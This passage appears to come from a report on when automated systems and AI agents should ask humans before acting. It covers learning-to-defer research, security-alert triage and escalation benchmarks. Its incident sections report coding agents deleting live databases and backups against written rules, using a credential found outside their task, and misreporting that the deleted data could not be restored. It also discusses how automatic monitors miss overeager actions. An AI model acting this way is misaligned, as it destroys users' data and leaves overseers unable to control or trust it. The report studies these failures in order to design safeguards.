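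DeCCaF's cost was 20% to 26% lower than the second model's and 9% to 15% lower than random assignment's. The researchers also tried two other cost ratios. Across all six scenarios, DeCCaF beat the method with separate models by 6% to 15%. But in the scenario with few flagged cases and the lowest cost for wrongful refusals, it beat random assignment in only 14 of 25 tests, which is no clear advantage. At that cost ratio, its predictions of which analysts would be right were worse than chance. A bank should therefore compare any such system with random assignment before relying on it.

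The experiment also fixed the second model's share at about a tenth of the cases, the same as each analyst's, so it measured how well DeCCaF divides work among people but not how much work it could save them.

### Ranking security alerts

Security operations centres, the teams that watch companies' computers for signs of attack, receive far more alerts than they can read. *Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)* (2025) cites a real dataset with an average of 176 security events per device per day. *Adaptive alert prioritisation in security operations centres via learning to defer* (Jalalvand, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2025) says that organisations often receive more than 10,000 alerts a day. At five minutes each, 10,000 alerts would occupy about 104 analysts working eight-hour shifts.

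Jalalvand and colleagues designed a system that keeps learning from analysts while it runs. Four machine-learning models together give each alert one of five priorities, from normal to critical. If an analyst has already ranked an identical alert, the system reuses that ranking. For the remaining alerts, an agent either accepts the models' priority or sends the alert to an analyst, based on that priority and on how analysts ranked similar alerts.

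The agent learns by reinforcement learning, which means it tries actions and adjusts to the rewards. It loses 5 points for a needless escalation and gets nothing for accepting a priority. When the analyst corrects the priority, the agent gains points depending on the correct priority, with 9 points for critical. Suppose an alert has probability e of being misranked, and its correct priority is critical if so. Escalating it earns 9e - 5(1 - e) points on average, which is positive when e is above 5/14, or about 36%.

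| Correct priority | Points for a useful escalation | Asking pays if the chance of an error is above |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | 9 | 36% |
| High | 7 | 42% |
| Medium | 5 | 50% |
| Low | 3 | 63% |
| Normal | 1 | 83% |

*The last column follows from the rewards of Jalalvand and colleagues and ignores any effect on later rewards.*

These rewards discourage the agent from asking. If missing a critical alert were 400 times as bad as asking a question, the ratio in the grid example, the agent should ask whenever the chance of an error is above 0.25%. Jalalvand and colleagues say that users can change the rewards, and a company should base them on its own costs.

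The researchers tested the system on two public collections of network traffic, UNSW-NB15 and CICIDS2017. On UNSW-NB15, they report that its accuracy on critical alerts was 13% to 16% higher than the comparison methods' accuracy. It also sent analysts 37% fewer alerts. On CICIDS2017, they report that its accuracy on critical alerts was 60% to 67% higher. It also reduced misrankings of high-priority alerts by 98%.

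These tests used the dataset's correct answers in place of a human analyst, so every response was right and immediate. The results show that the agent can learn where the models make mistakes, but not how well it would work with real people. Perfect answers also make reusing old rankings look safer than it is. If a real analyst wrongly marked an attack as normal, the system would repeat the mistake every time an identical alert arrived, without asking anyone again.

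### Isolate first, then report

A bank can usually leave a suspicious application pending, because a fraudster cannot misuse an account that the bank hasn't opened. But an intruder already inside a company's network can copy files or move to other machines while an analyst reads the alert. The agent may therefore need to contain the threat before anyone has confirmed it, for example by isolating the machine from the network.

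The stopping rule from the Knight Capital example, q > s/r, left out one-off costs. Isolating a computer often has one, such as lost work and a technician's time. Here q is the probability that an intruder controls the machine, r the cost per minute of leaving the intruder connected and s the cost per minute of isolation. If an analyst takes m minutes to decide, a one-off cost of k adds k/m to the cost of each minute of isolation, so the agent should isolate first when:

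q > (s + k/m)/r

The length of the wait now matters: the slower the analysts are, the less evidence the agent needs before it isolates a machine.

| Machine | r | s | k | Isolate first if an analyst needs 2 minutes | Isolate first if an analyst needs 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office laptop | $200 | $1 | $60 | q above 15.5% | q above 1.5% |
| Payment server | $10,000 | $5,000 | $20,000 | Never | q above 57% |
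| Pump controller at a waterworks | $1,000 | $3,000 | $10,000 | Never | Never |

*All costs are invented.*

Isolating first makes most sense for the laptop. One employee loses half an hour, and an analyst can reconnect the machine, but nobody can recall files an intruder has copied. Isolating the pump controller would do more damage than the likely attack, so the agent should call someone at once and look for a narrower measure, such as blocking the account the intruder is using.

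Cutting a laptop's network connection while leaving it switched on preserves evidence in its memory, but the security team needs a separate connection to inspect and restore it. The agent should report to the analyst what it cut off, why, and how to undo it. Otherwise she has to investigate the agent's action as well as the attack.

A low threshold can cause trouble when many alerts cross it together. If 5% of a day's 10,000 alerts led the agent to isolate a laptop, 500 employees could lose their connections, and the technicians who restore them would have a queue like the one for Waymo's agents. The one-off cost k would then be much higher than $60. A company could let the agent isolate up to, say, 20 machines an hour on its own and, beyond that, have it ask a person one question about the whole group.

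### Attackers who learn the rule

Unlike storms or broken sensors, attackers can study a company's escalation rule. An attacker who knows which alerts the system handles alone can try to make an intrusion resemble them. The stored rankings are an obvious target, since an attack that produces the same alert as a harmless event will never reach an analyst. An attacker can also set off hundreds of false alerts to keep the analysts busy, or imitate an infection on important machines so that the agent disconnects them. The limit on automatic isolation also helps against these fake infections.

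Learning to defer has no built-in defence against attackers who adapt, because it assumes that future cases will resemble the records it learned from. *Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack* (2019) instead models the choice of which alerts to investigate as a game. The attacker knows the full state of the system and picks the best attack against the defender's current policy. The defender looks for a policy that performs well against such attacks. The policy is partly random, so the attacker cannot be certain which alerts will be investigated.

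Randomizing which alerts analysts check can reduce the damage from attacks without adding to the analysts' work. Suppose they have time to check only one of two kinds of alert. The first kind reveals an attack that would do $30,000 of damage, and the second an attack that would do $10,000. If the analysts always check the first kind, the attacker uses the second method and does $10,000 of damage every time. If they choose at random, checking the first kind three times in four and the second kind otherwise, either method does $7,500 of damage on average, so the attacker gains nothing by switching.

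Random checks conflict with the rule of sending each case to whoever is more likely to be right, since they sometimes use an analyst's time on an alert that the model would have handled correctly. A security team can reasonably accept some of that waste, because if it always follows a fixed rule, its accuracy may fall below last month's measurement as soon as an attacker works the rule out.

### Analysts who tire

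The methods so far also assume that an analyst is as good at the end of a shift as at the beginning. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. They correctly cleared 83% of healthy patients in the early morning and 72% in the late morning. If security analysts tire similarly, a deferral rule based on their average accuracy would send them too many cases late in a shift.

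Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, built a system called FALCON that counts the cases it has sent to a person. They assume that people improve briefly as they warm up and then get worse with each further case. In one of their example curves, for a session of 200 cases, a person starts at 90% accuracy, reaches almost 100% after ten referred cases, and falls to 85% after 75 and 72% after 100. If the model's accuracy is a constant 80%, sending this person more than about 82 cases lowers the accuracy of the whole system.

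Each question can therefore tire the analyst and lead to a mistake on a later case. FALCON is trained to account for this through reinforcement learning. Its reward is the number of correct decisions over the whole session, and a penalty keeps the number of referrals within a chosen range. It can learn to handle a moderately difficult case itself so that the analyst has more attention left for a harder one.

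Zhang and colleagues tested FALCON on four image datasets, with simulated people as the human decision-makers. They scored each method by its average accuracy over all levels of coverage, from the person deciding everything to the model deciding everything. On a task with 100 kinds of object, FALCON scored 74.0 and the best competing method 71.0. On the other three tasks, FALCON led by 0.9 to 1.5 points. Its lead on the 100-object task grew to 4.2 points when the simulated people tired quickly in a way absent from FALCON's training, and was about 2.5 points when they stayed sharp throughout.

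Their simple model of fatigue assumes that every case is equally tiring and that people don't recover until the next session. But real analysts take breaks, and reconstructing an intrusion is probably more tiring than dismissing an obvious false alarm. For a small team, limiting referrals per shift and rotating analysts more often might achieve much of the same benefit.

Mou and colleagues' system learns how people's accuracy changes over a session instead of assuming a particular fatigue curve, and it can also use the results of recent cases. They simulated experts whose accuracy followed the same pattern as that of three real people who had labelled images. With these simulated experts, the system was 3.3, 2.2 and 0.9 percentage points more accurate than ordinary learning to defer. Replaying the people's actual answers gave similar gains of 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points, though with 200 answers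 per person the smallest gain could be due to chance.

Most of the improvement came from knowing how people's performance usually changes during a session. When the researchers withheld all information about recent answers, accuracy fell by at most 0.36 points. That information became more useful when a person's accuracy dropped unexpectedly. A simpler version, with a separate deferral rule for each position in the session, did about as well as the full system. This suggests a company could start by setting different thresholds for different hours of the shift.

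A manager could use stored results like these to monitor individual workers, so Mou and colleagues recommend restricting the data to deferral decisions. Analysts who expect the company to judge them on every answer may also become more cautious, which would change the behaviour the system is meant to predict.

### Records that the model has selected

Learning to defer requires records of human decisions on cases where the right answer is known, and these are scarce. When Alves and colleagues built FiFAR, they found only two public datasets of real decisions suitable for systems with several experts. One had 4,374 chest X-rays and the other 1,471 tweets, and neither concerned fraud or security. The simulated analysts in most studies make errors according to a formula, which may be much easier for a system to learn than a real person's habits.

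In *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations*, Ramgolam, Carneiro and Chen (2025) use as few as 20 of a person's decisions to predict what she would have decided on thousands of other cases, then train a deferral system on the predictions. They report results close to those of a system trained on complete records. But in their tests with ten kinds of image, each simulated expert was always right on eight kinds and always wrong on the other two. FiFAR's results suggest that such clear-cut skills are much easier to learn than the mixed skills of a normal team.

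The survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) lists another approach, from Kim and Dán (2022). Their system asked analysts for feedback mainly on alerts that could change a decision, and it used that feedback about three times as efficiently, also in a simulation.

Real records have a different weakness once the system is running, because the model selects which cases people see. Suppose an analyst is right on 80% of a certain kind of alert and the model on 70%, so she should get these alerts. There is still about a 26% chance that she gets at least two of her first five wrong. The system may then estimate that she is less accurate than the model and stop sending her such alerts. It cannot correct that estimate, because it no longer receives her answers. Mou and colleagues point out that, for the same reason, a system that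 rarely defers cannot detect when a tired expert has recovered.

The selection can also make good analysts look bad. If the system gives the hardest cases to its best analyst, her error rate will rise even though her skill hasn't changed. Alves and colleagues note in the DeCCaF paper that this could be unfair to her, since companies routinely evaluate analysts on their results. A system that treats the higher error rate as a loss of skill would also send her fewer of the hard cases, where her skill is most useful.

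The proposed remedy is to give every analyst some randomly chosen cases from time to time. If a security centre with 10,000 alerts a day picked 2% at random, checking them would take analysts about 17 hours a day, roughly the work of two full-time people. The sample would include alerts that the model would have handled alone, so it would also reveal alerts the model should have escalated. An attacker could not fully avoid the sample by imitating harmless events.

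Random checks are much less informative about rare events. If one alert in 100 is a real attack, the daily sample of 200 contains only about two. The centre could check suspicious alerts more often, as long as it records each alert's chance of being selected. When it calculates error rates, it would count an alert with a 10% chance as ten alerts and one with a 1% chance as 100. This corrects the bias from checking suspicious alerts more often, without taking up most of the analysts' time with harmless ones. However, a single missed attack among the rarely checked alerts can change the estimate substantially, so the centre would probably need months of checks to estimate confidently how many attacks the model lets through.

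## Software agents that changed live systems without asking

An agent that deletes a company's database may do permanent damage, unlike one that mistakenly isolates a laptop, which a security team can reconnect. Companies now let coding agents, which write software and run commands, work on the systems their customers use, and some of these agents have taken destructive steps nobody requested. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage without an attacker, although Cyera sells products for controlling such agents. *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show* (Landymore, 2026) describes a Swedish reality show that reportedly lost the final cut of its next season this way. In the best-documented cases the agent had no deadline, so asking would have taken only a few minutes of someone's time.

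### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings. On 24 April 2026 its coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing. The founder, Jer Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent ran into a mismatch in its login details and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. It used an access token, a kind of password for programs, that it found in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web domains, but it also allowed the agent to delete volumes. One command, which took nine seconds, deleted the live database and the backups stored in the same volume.

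The next morning, people arrived to collect cars and the rental firms had no record of them. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and helped the firms rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware (2026).

The agent should have stopped because nobody had asked it to delete anything and it needed a credential from outside its task. Its written instructions also prohibited destructive commands that the user hadn't requested. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. This explanation fits the events, but it is weak evidence because a language model can produce a plausible explanation whether or not it is the real one.

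In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's Abdelwahab explains that people had 48 hours to undo a deletion made on the company's website, while deletions by programs took effect at once. Railway has since applied the delay to both. Crane complains that Railway offers no way to restrict a token, but Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed and the setup page didn't make the choice obvious. The narrower tokens he lists limit which projects a program can reach, but apparently not whether it can delete things there, which is the restriction Crane needed.

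### An engineer who watched it happen

In *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, Alexey Grigorev describes a loss on 26 February 2026 that an approval prompt might not have prevented. He was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to move a website to Amazon's cloud service, AWS. The agent advised keeping the site separate from his existing course platform, but he combined them to save $5 to $10 a month.

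Both used Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud resources and records them in a "state file". Grigorev had left this file on his old computer, so Terraform had no record of the existing resources and began creating duplicates. He stopped it and told the agent to delete only the duplicates. Meanwhile he copied over an archive containing the state file, and the agent unpacked it without his noticing. Terraform's records now included the live course platform. The agent then said it would run Terraform's "destroy" command because that would be "cleaner and simpler" than removing the duplicates another way.

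Grigorev saw the message, thought it sounded logical and let the agent continue. The command deleted the platform, including a database with two and a half years of students' work, and its automatic backups. AWS restored the database 24 hours later from a copy that he could not see.

Grigorev would probably have approved the command if the agent had asked. He needed to see a list of what it would delete. Terraform normally shows one and waits for confirmation, but the agent ran it with automatic approval. Grigorev now reads every plan and runs the commands himself.

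### A freeze at Replit and a disputed outage at Amazon

In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing an agent from Replit, a company whose tools let people build software by describing it. He had told the agent not to proceed without approval, and the project was under a "code and action freeze", according to Fortune (2025). The agent still deleted live records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. It then wrongly told Lemkin that he could not restore them. After an accident, people should check the damage without relying on the agent that caused it.

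The freeze evidently did not remove the agent's access to the data. Replit's *Development and production databases* describes a stronger safeguard, in which the agent can read a copy of the live database but cannot change the original. Changes to the database's structure take effect only when the user publishes a new version. Replit then flags any changes that could remove data, lets the user test them on a copy, and waits for approval.

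The facts are less clear in Amazon's case. Reuters relayed a Financial Times report that Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, had decided to "delete and recreate the environment" in December 2025, interrupting a customer system for 13 hours. Amazon blames user error, specifically a role with the wrong access settings, and says the interruption affected one cost-reporting service in one of its 39 regions. It denies the newspaper's claim of a second outage.

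The Decoder (2026) quotes Amazon's statement that Kiro asks for authorisation by default. Tech Newsday's *AWS outage tied to AI coding assistant’s mistake* (2026) reports that Kiro normally needed approval from two people but had inherited its operator's wider permissions. These accounts are compatible. Amazon disputed the cause but did not describe what Kiro did, so the agent may well have deleted the environment because the role allowed it to. Amazon responded by requiring a second engineer to review production access, which restricts the authority of both people and agents to make changes.

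### Confident but not authorised

A confidence threshold would probably not have prevented these losses. If the PocketOS agent's confidence that the volume held only test data was 99.9%, it would have passed even the grid agent's threshold of 99.75%.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* distinguishes honest mistakes, such as believing a shared resource is a test copy, from overeager behaviour, in which an agent understands the goal but does more than the user would approve. Either can happen without the agent having any doubt, and an overeager agent may even be right that its action will work. Anthropic's incident log includes an agent that met a login error and began searching files for other tokens, much as the PocketOS agent did.

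Even if deleting the volume had been certain to fix the mismatch, the decision was Crane's to make. Irreversible actions therefore need a rule that applies however confident the agent is. Crane and Lemkin had both written such rules, and their agents broke them. A rule like this is reliable only if the system that receives the command enforces it.

### Sorting five operations

Designers can sort operations into permission classes by asking whether someone can undo each one and how many people it affects.

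| Operation | Can someone undo it? | Who is affected? | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restart one server | Yes, within a minute | A few customers | Act and record it. |
| Return all 12 servers to last week's software | Usually | Every customer | Try one server, then ask. |
| Delete a test database the agent created an hour ago | No | Nobody else | Act, but delay the deletion by 48 hours. |
| Email every customer about a fault | No | Every customer | A person approves the text. |
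| Delete the live database of orders | No | Every customer | The agent has no permission to do it. |

The agent should test the second operation on one server first, even though the shop can reinstall the new software. Knight Capital made its losses worse by going back to old software on seven working servers. Confidence still matters within a class, so an agent that is allowed to restart a server should ask the operator if it has little idea whether a restart will help.

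The cloud platform, rather than the agent, should decide which class an operation belongs to. By its own account, the PocketOS agent mistook a live volume for a test one, so it would have put the last operation in the table in the same class as the third. The platform can look up which volumes serve customers when the command arrives. It also has to classify a command by what it does rather than how it is worded. Anthropic's checking program, for example, examines the contents of a script before letting the agent run it.

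### Making destructive steps slow

Papapanagiotou (2025), in conference slides on agents for on-call engineers, proposes that agents have read-only access by default. Any change would require a reason, a link to the relevant ticket, a person's confirmation and a dry run, which shows what a command would do without executing it. The dry run would have helped Grigorev most, because seeing the course database on the list of items to be removed would have contradicted his belief that the agent was removing duplicates.

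The agent also must not be able to give the confirmation itself. Crane suggests having someone type the volume's name or reply to a text message or email. But an agent can type a name, and it can answer an email if it has access to the mailbox. It is safer to send the prompt to a phone or account for which the agent has no credentials.

Delaying deletion protects data even when everyone approves the wrong action. It also lowers the threshold for acting without asking. Suppose a question costs $500, as on the grid. If permanently losing a database costs $200,000 but restoring it within the delay costs only $2,000 in lost business, the threshold falls from 99.75% to 75%, and the agent needs to ask much less often. Recovery depends on somebody noticing the deletion in time. Crane alerted Railway within ten minutes, but nobody may open an old archive for months. A delay also doesn't help when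 an agent publishes a secret, because others can copy it immediately.

At both PocketOS and Grigorev's course platform, the ordinary backups disappeared along with the database. In each case the cloud provider could still recover data that the customer could not see. Grigorev now keeps backups outside Terraform's control. Every night an automatic program restores one to a new database and checks that the data is readable. He has also switched on deletion protection, but he notes that a command can switch it off. An agent with all his permissions could run that command, so at least one backup should require credentials that the agent doesn't have.

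### When approval becomes a habit

Asking a person to approve every step may protect almost nobody. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's requests to run a command. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the permission checks turned off.

Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the approval rate alone proves little. Anthropic therefore had a research firm recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and replace one request partway through each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time overall, with a rate of about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Auto mode, in which a second model checks the agent's actions, blocked 89% of the same commands.

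The people and the automatic check together would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the check alone. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so engineers guarding their own database would probably do better. But the testers missed most of the dangerous commands even early in a session, so habit can't be the whole explanation. Many may not have understood what they were approving. Anthropic also has an interest in this result, because it benefits if customers let its agent run longer without interruption.

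The automatic check missed 17% of 52 real overeager actions in an earlier test, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the check had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, it might treat a request to clean up proposed code as permission to overwrite the project's shared history.

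People seem to pay more attention when they are asked to approve a whole plan rather than a single command. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual commands. Some of these rejections may reflect taste rather than caution, but the difference supports asking rarely and about whole plans. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The permission classes make this practical by limiting how many decisions need the operator's attention.

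### Agents as first responders

Software companies keep engineers on call to deal with faults at any hour. Tane (2026), who sells an agent that does this work, argues in *On-Call Is Now Theatre* that agents should respond first and page an engineer only for new kinds of problem. Companies set their alert limits high, he says, to avoid waking engineers. An agent could investigate thousands of weaker signals, such as a 3% rise in response time, and catch faults earlier.

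Anthropic already uses its model Claude to investigate faults in the system that builds and tests its software. In one example from Anthropic's *Claude on call*, an engineer learned at 10 pm that about 44 tests were not running. Claude traced the problem to a setting that someone had switched on that morning.

Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, replies that agents will probably handle many faults well but will one day meet one that is too complex for them. They may attempt a fix that makes the fault worse, then try others, instead of paging someone. Engineers would arrive late and have to separate the original fault from the agents' changes, perhaps while the agents kept making more. He points to OpenAI's agents, which broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test in July 2026, as evidence that agents pursue goals in unexpected ways.

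The two writers disagree mainly about whether an agent can recognise that a problem is new before it acts. Tane's plan assumes that it can, but a model's confidence may be high even when the case is unfamiliar. His first steps are more cautious than his argument. He would give an agent read access, point it at the noisiest alert, and compare its conclusions with the engineers' for two weeks. He also wants most fixes to arrive as proposed code changes that a person accepts or rejects. Hochstein's scenario can happen only once the agent can change the live system by itself.

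A two-week trial would provide little evidence about that later stage. If a serious, unfamiliar fault occurs once every two months on average, the chance of seeing one during the trial is only about 21%. The noisiest alert is also likely to be among the easiest to dismiss. Bainbridge's warning about lost practice would also apply to on-call engineers.

Few companies seem ready for the failure Hochstein describes. Faye (2026), in *Human in the loop is not yet an AI agent recovery plan*, reports on a small survey of 25 technology and security leaders. None of the 19 with agents in live use let them take high-risk actions without human involvement. But only four of the 25 had tested how they would handle an incident involving AI. Eleven admitted gaps in their ability to reconstruct what an agent had done, which is information an engineer needs when arriving after several failed fixes.

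A limit on attempts would also help. Claude Code's auto mode returns to asking the user after the automatic check blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. A company could similarly limit failed repairs, so that after two, the agent loses its permission to make changes and pages an engineer with a list of everything it has altered. The limit has to cover all the agents working on the fault, or a second agent could continue where the first stopped. The agent also needs the restrictions on irreversible actions from the start, because a limit on attempts would not help if the first repair deleted the database.

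## Testing and training language models to escalate

Permissions can keep an agent away from a live database, but the agent still has to judge when to ask an operator before doing something it is permitted to do. Many newer agents run on language models. A model's threshold for escalating emerges from its training and can't simply be set by an engineer, so researchers have to infer it from the model's behavior.

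### Thresholds nobody chose

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju measured the thresholds of eight models, a smaller and a larger one from each of four families. The models predicted recorded human decisions, such as whether a guest cancelled a hotel booking, whether a lender approved a loan, or which of two films a user rated higher. Each case came with a hint about accuracy, for example that lenders approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. After each prediction, the model chose whether to act on it or escalate.

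The researchers compared cases with different accuracies to estimate the accuracy at which each model escalated half the time, which they call its implicit threshold.

| Model | Implicit threshold | Cost ratio that would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
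| Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% | none |

*The cost ratio is the cost of an error divided by the cost of a question. The last column follows from the threshold rule.*

A threshold above 100% comes from extending a fitted line. It means the model would escalate more than half its cases even if it were certain to be right. Model size did not consistently predict how readily a model escalated. The larger Qwen model escalated more readily than the smaller one, but the larger GPT-5 model escalated less readily.

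The researchers had not yet told the models how bad an error was compared with a question, so none of these thresholds is wrong in itself. But a company that installs GPT-5-mini without giving it this information gets an agent that behaves as if an error were about twice as bad as a question, whereas in the grid example an error was 400 times as bad.

The researchers also removed the hint and used each model's escalation rate to estimate how accurate it expected to be. These estimates averaged between 76% and 97%, while actual accuracy averaged between 75% and 80%. GPT-5-mini looked well calibrated on average, with an expected accuracy of 80% and an actual accuracy of 78%, but it was underconfident by up to 38 points on loans and overconfident by up to 27 points on judging whether online comments were toxic. The estimates are rough because the method assumes that a model treats its own doubts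 as it would a stated accuracy.

### Teaching the arithmetic

The researchers then told two of the models that a wrong answer was four times as bad as escalating. At that ratio, a model should escalate when its answer is less than 75% likely to be correct.

| What the model had | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| The accuracy hint | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| The hint and the costs | 63.9% | 75.8% |
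| The hint and more reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| The hint, the costs and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

*Share of choices between acting and escalating that were correct at a cost ratio of 4, from DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju.*

More reasoning alone did not help Qwen3.5-9B choose when to escalate. Its predictions improved, but it escalated less and acted too often. Even at its best, GPT-5-mini chose wrong about one time in eight, although the prompt contained both numbers needed for the calculation.

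Fine-tuning, which means further training on examples, worked much better. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained Qwen3.5-9B to read the accuracy from the hint, multiply the error rate by the cost ratio, and escalate if the result was above 1. With an accuracy of 91%, the error rate is 9%, so the model should act when the cost ratio is 4 (a result of 0.36) and escalate when it is 20 (a result of 1.8). The trained model made the correct choice almost 100% of the time, even on film ratings, which it had not seen in training.

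Without the hint, its score dropped to about 84%. The model still did the arithmetic correctly, but it made up the accuracy, usually choosing a figure between 75% and 85%. This does no harm at a cost ratio of 50, because the threshold is 98% and every figure in that range leads to escalation. At a ratio of 4, only 48% to 68% of its choices were correct. With the grid's threshold of 99.75%, this model would escalate everything.

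The training therefore taught the model how to use an accuracy figure but not how to estimate its own accuracy. A company could supply that figure, for example from a log of how often the agent's similar plans had worked in the past.

### Gaps that appear during the work

An agent often discovers partway through a task that it lacks a fact it needs. *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026), from the data company Scale AI, tests whether agents notice such gaps. Half of its 300 tasks involve changing software and half involve writing SQL database queries. Each task has three to five gaps, for a total of 1,131. One query task is to find "quick pit stops", with no definition of "quick". Another is about schools in northern California but names southern ones.

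The agent can question a simulated human, a second language model that has a list of the missing facts. The simulated human supplies a fact only if a question targets it, and otherwise replies "irrelevant question". The researchers kept only tasks that agents could rarely solve without this help.

Most gaps become visible only after the agent starts work. Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 61% of the gaps in the SQL tasks when it could explore the databases, but only 11% when it had just the task description. A company that lets an agent ask questions only at the start would therefore miss most of the questions the agent needs to ask.

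The benchmark's main score, Ask-F1, combines precision, the share of questions that target a real gap, with recall, the share of gaps that the agent resolves:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Trinh and colleagues give the example of an agent that asks 50 questions and resolves four of five gaps. Its recall is 80% but its precision is 8%, so it scores 14.5%. The table compares this agent with two others. It also adds each agent's cost at the grid's prices of $500 per question and $200,000 per error, assuming every unresolved gap leads to an error.

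| Questions asked | Gaps resolved, out of 5 | Precision | Recall | Ask-F1 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4 | 8% | 80% | 14.5% | $225,000 |
| 5 | 4 | 80% | 80% | 80% | $202,500 |
| 1 | 1 | 100% | 20% | 33% | $800,500 |

Ask-F1 ranks the agent that asks one question above the agent that asks 50, although the first agent's errors cost far more. The score weights precision and recall equally, regardless of what missed and needless escalations cost. A grid company should look at precision and recall separately. Also, 50 questions in a row could overwhelm an operator, in which case $500 is too low an estimate of the cost of each one.

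| Model | SQL, all facts given | SQL, must ask | Software, all facts given | Software, must ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 69.1% | 9.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 84.7% | 5.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 67.3% | 1.3% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% |

*Share of tasks that each model solved in at least one of three attempts, from Trinh and colleagues.*

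The scores fall so far partly because an agent has to resolve every gap to solve a task. If Claude Opus 4.6 had an independent 61% chance of resolving each gap, it would resolve all four in a typical SQL task about 14% of the time. It would do so at least once in three attempts about 36% of the time, which is close to the measured 39.3%. An agent on a live system usually gets one attempt, so 14% is probably a better guide to the success rate an operator would see.

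The models also failed in different ways. The GPT models seldom detected that anything was missing and went ahead with wrong values. Claude Opus 4.6 detected it more often, but in 45% of one group of its failures, it wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck and submitted an answer anyway. A program that monitors an agent's reasoning for signs of doubt might catch failures like Claude's, but it would miss those in which the model never detected a problem.

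### Rewarding good questions

Trinh and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train a smaller model, Qwen3 32B, to ask better questions. The model gained 0.3 points for each question that targeted a gap and lost 0.1 for each one that was irrelevant or repeated. At the end of each task, it received a bonus equal to the share of gaps it had found. In a task with four gaps, finding one earns 0.55 points including the bonus, so asking raises the expected reward if the question has more than about a 15% chance of hitting a new gap. These rewards encourage asking more than the rewards in Jalalvand and colleagues' security system, where escalating required a 36% chance of an error even for critical alerts.

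On tasks held back from training, the model's precision and recall both improved, and it solved more tasks. Training on SQL tasks improved its questions on software tasks, and vice versa. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the model learned a general skill of detecting doubts it cannot resolve alone. They may be right, but they tested on only 30 tasks in each field. Every task in both fields contained hidden gaps, so the model may partly have learned to expect them.

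Later models do much better on the benchmark. On the leaderboard in Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* on 5 December 2026, Meta's Muse Wonder 1.0 scored 79.67, Claude Fable 5.2 77.33, GPT-6 Astra 65.32 and Claude Opus 5.5 59.00, compared with 38.33 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 9.67 for GPT-5.4. The scores appear to be the percentage of all 300 tasks solved within three attempts. They therefore show that newer models resolve far more gaps, but they do not measure how many needless questions the models ask. Two-thirds of the tasks are public, so some developers may have trained on them.

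A newer version is not always better. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 32.33, below GPT-5.5's 39.67, although their margins of error overlap.

The instructions and software around a model also affect its success rate. In *HiL-Dynamics*, Trinh, Luu and colleagues (2026) ran the tasks in commercial coding tools. A strongly worded instruction to ask raised the success rate of OpenAI's Codex from 7% to 53%, but the same approach raised Claude Code's only from 3% to 12%. Claude Code tended to infer missing facts from the existing code, so it responded better to a rule against doing that, but its best result was still only 15%. An instruction that works with one agent therefore may not work with another.

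### Stopping before the damage

Asking is not much use if the agent has already acted. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents stop before acting, using 263 pairs of tasks in simulated workplaces. The agent should carry out one task in each pair, while the other differs in a single detail that makes it right to refuse or ask. An agent gets credit for a pair only if it handles both tasks correctly, so one that always acts or always refuses scores zero, and one that chooses at random scores at most 25% on average.

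The two best of the 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, scored 59.5% and 59.4%. On average, the models were right 80.6% of the time when they should have acted and 59.1% of the time when they should have stopped. They were no more careful on tasks that involved changes, where they correctly held back 58.5% of the time, than on tasks that only asked for information, where they did so 61.8% of the time.

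Models did worst when the reason to stop was conflicting evidence, scoring 28% on average. This is worrying for control rooms, since conflicting evidence was central to the Ohio blackout and the crash of Air France 447. When the reason to stop emerged during a task, the agent had already received the crucial information in 74% of the failures. Seven models cancelled a flight before noticing that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other. Three attempted a $5 million transfer that failed only because the simulated account held too little money.

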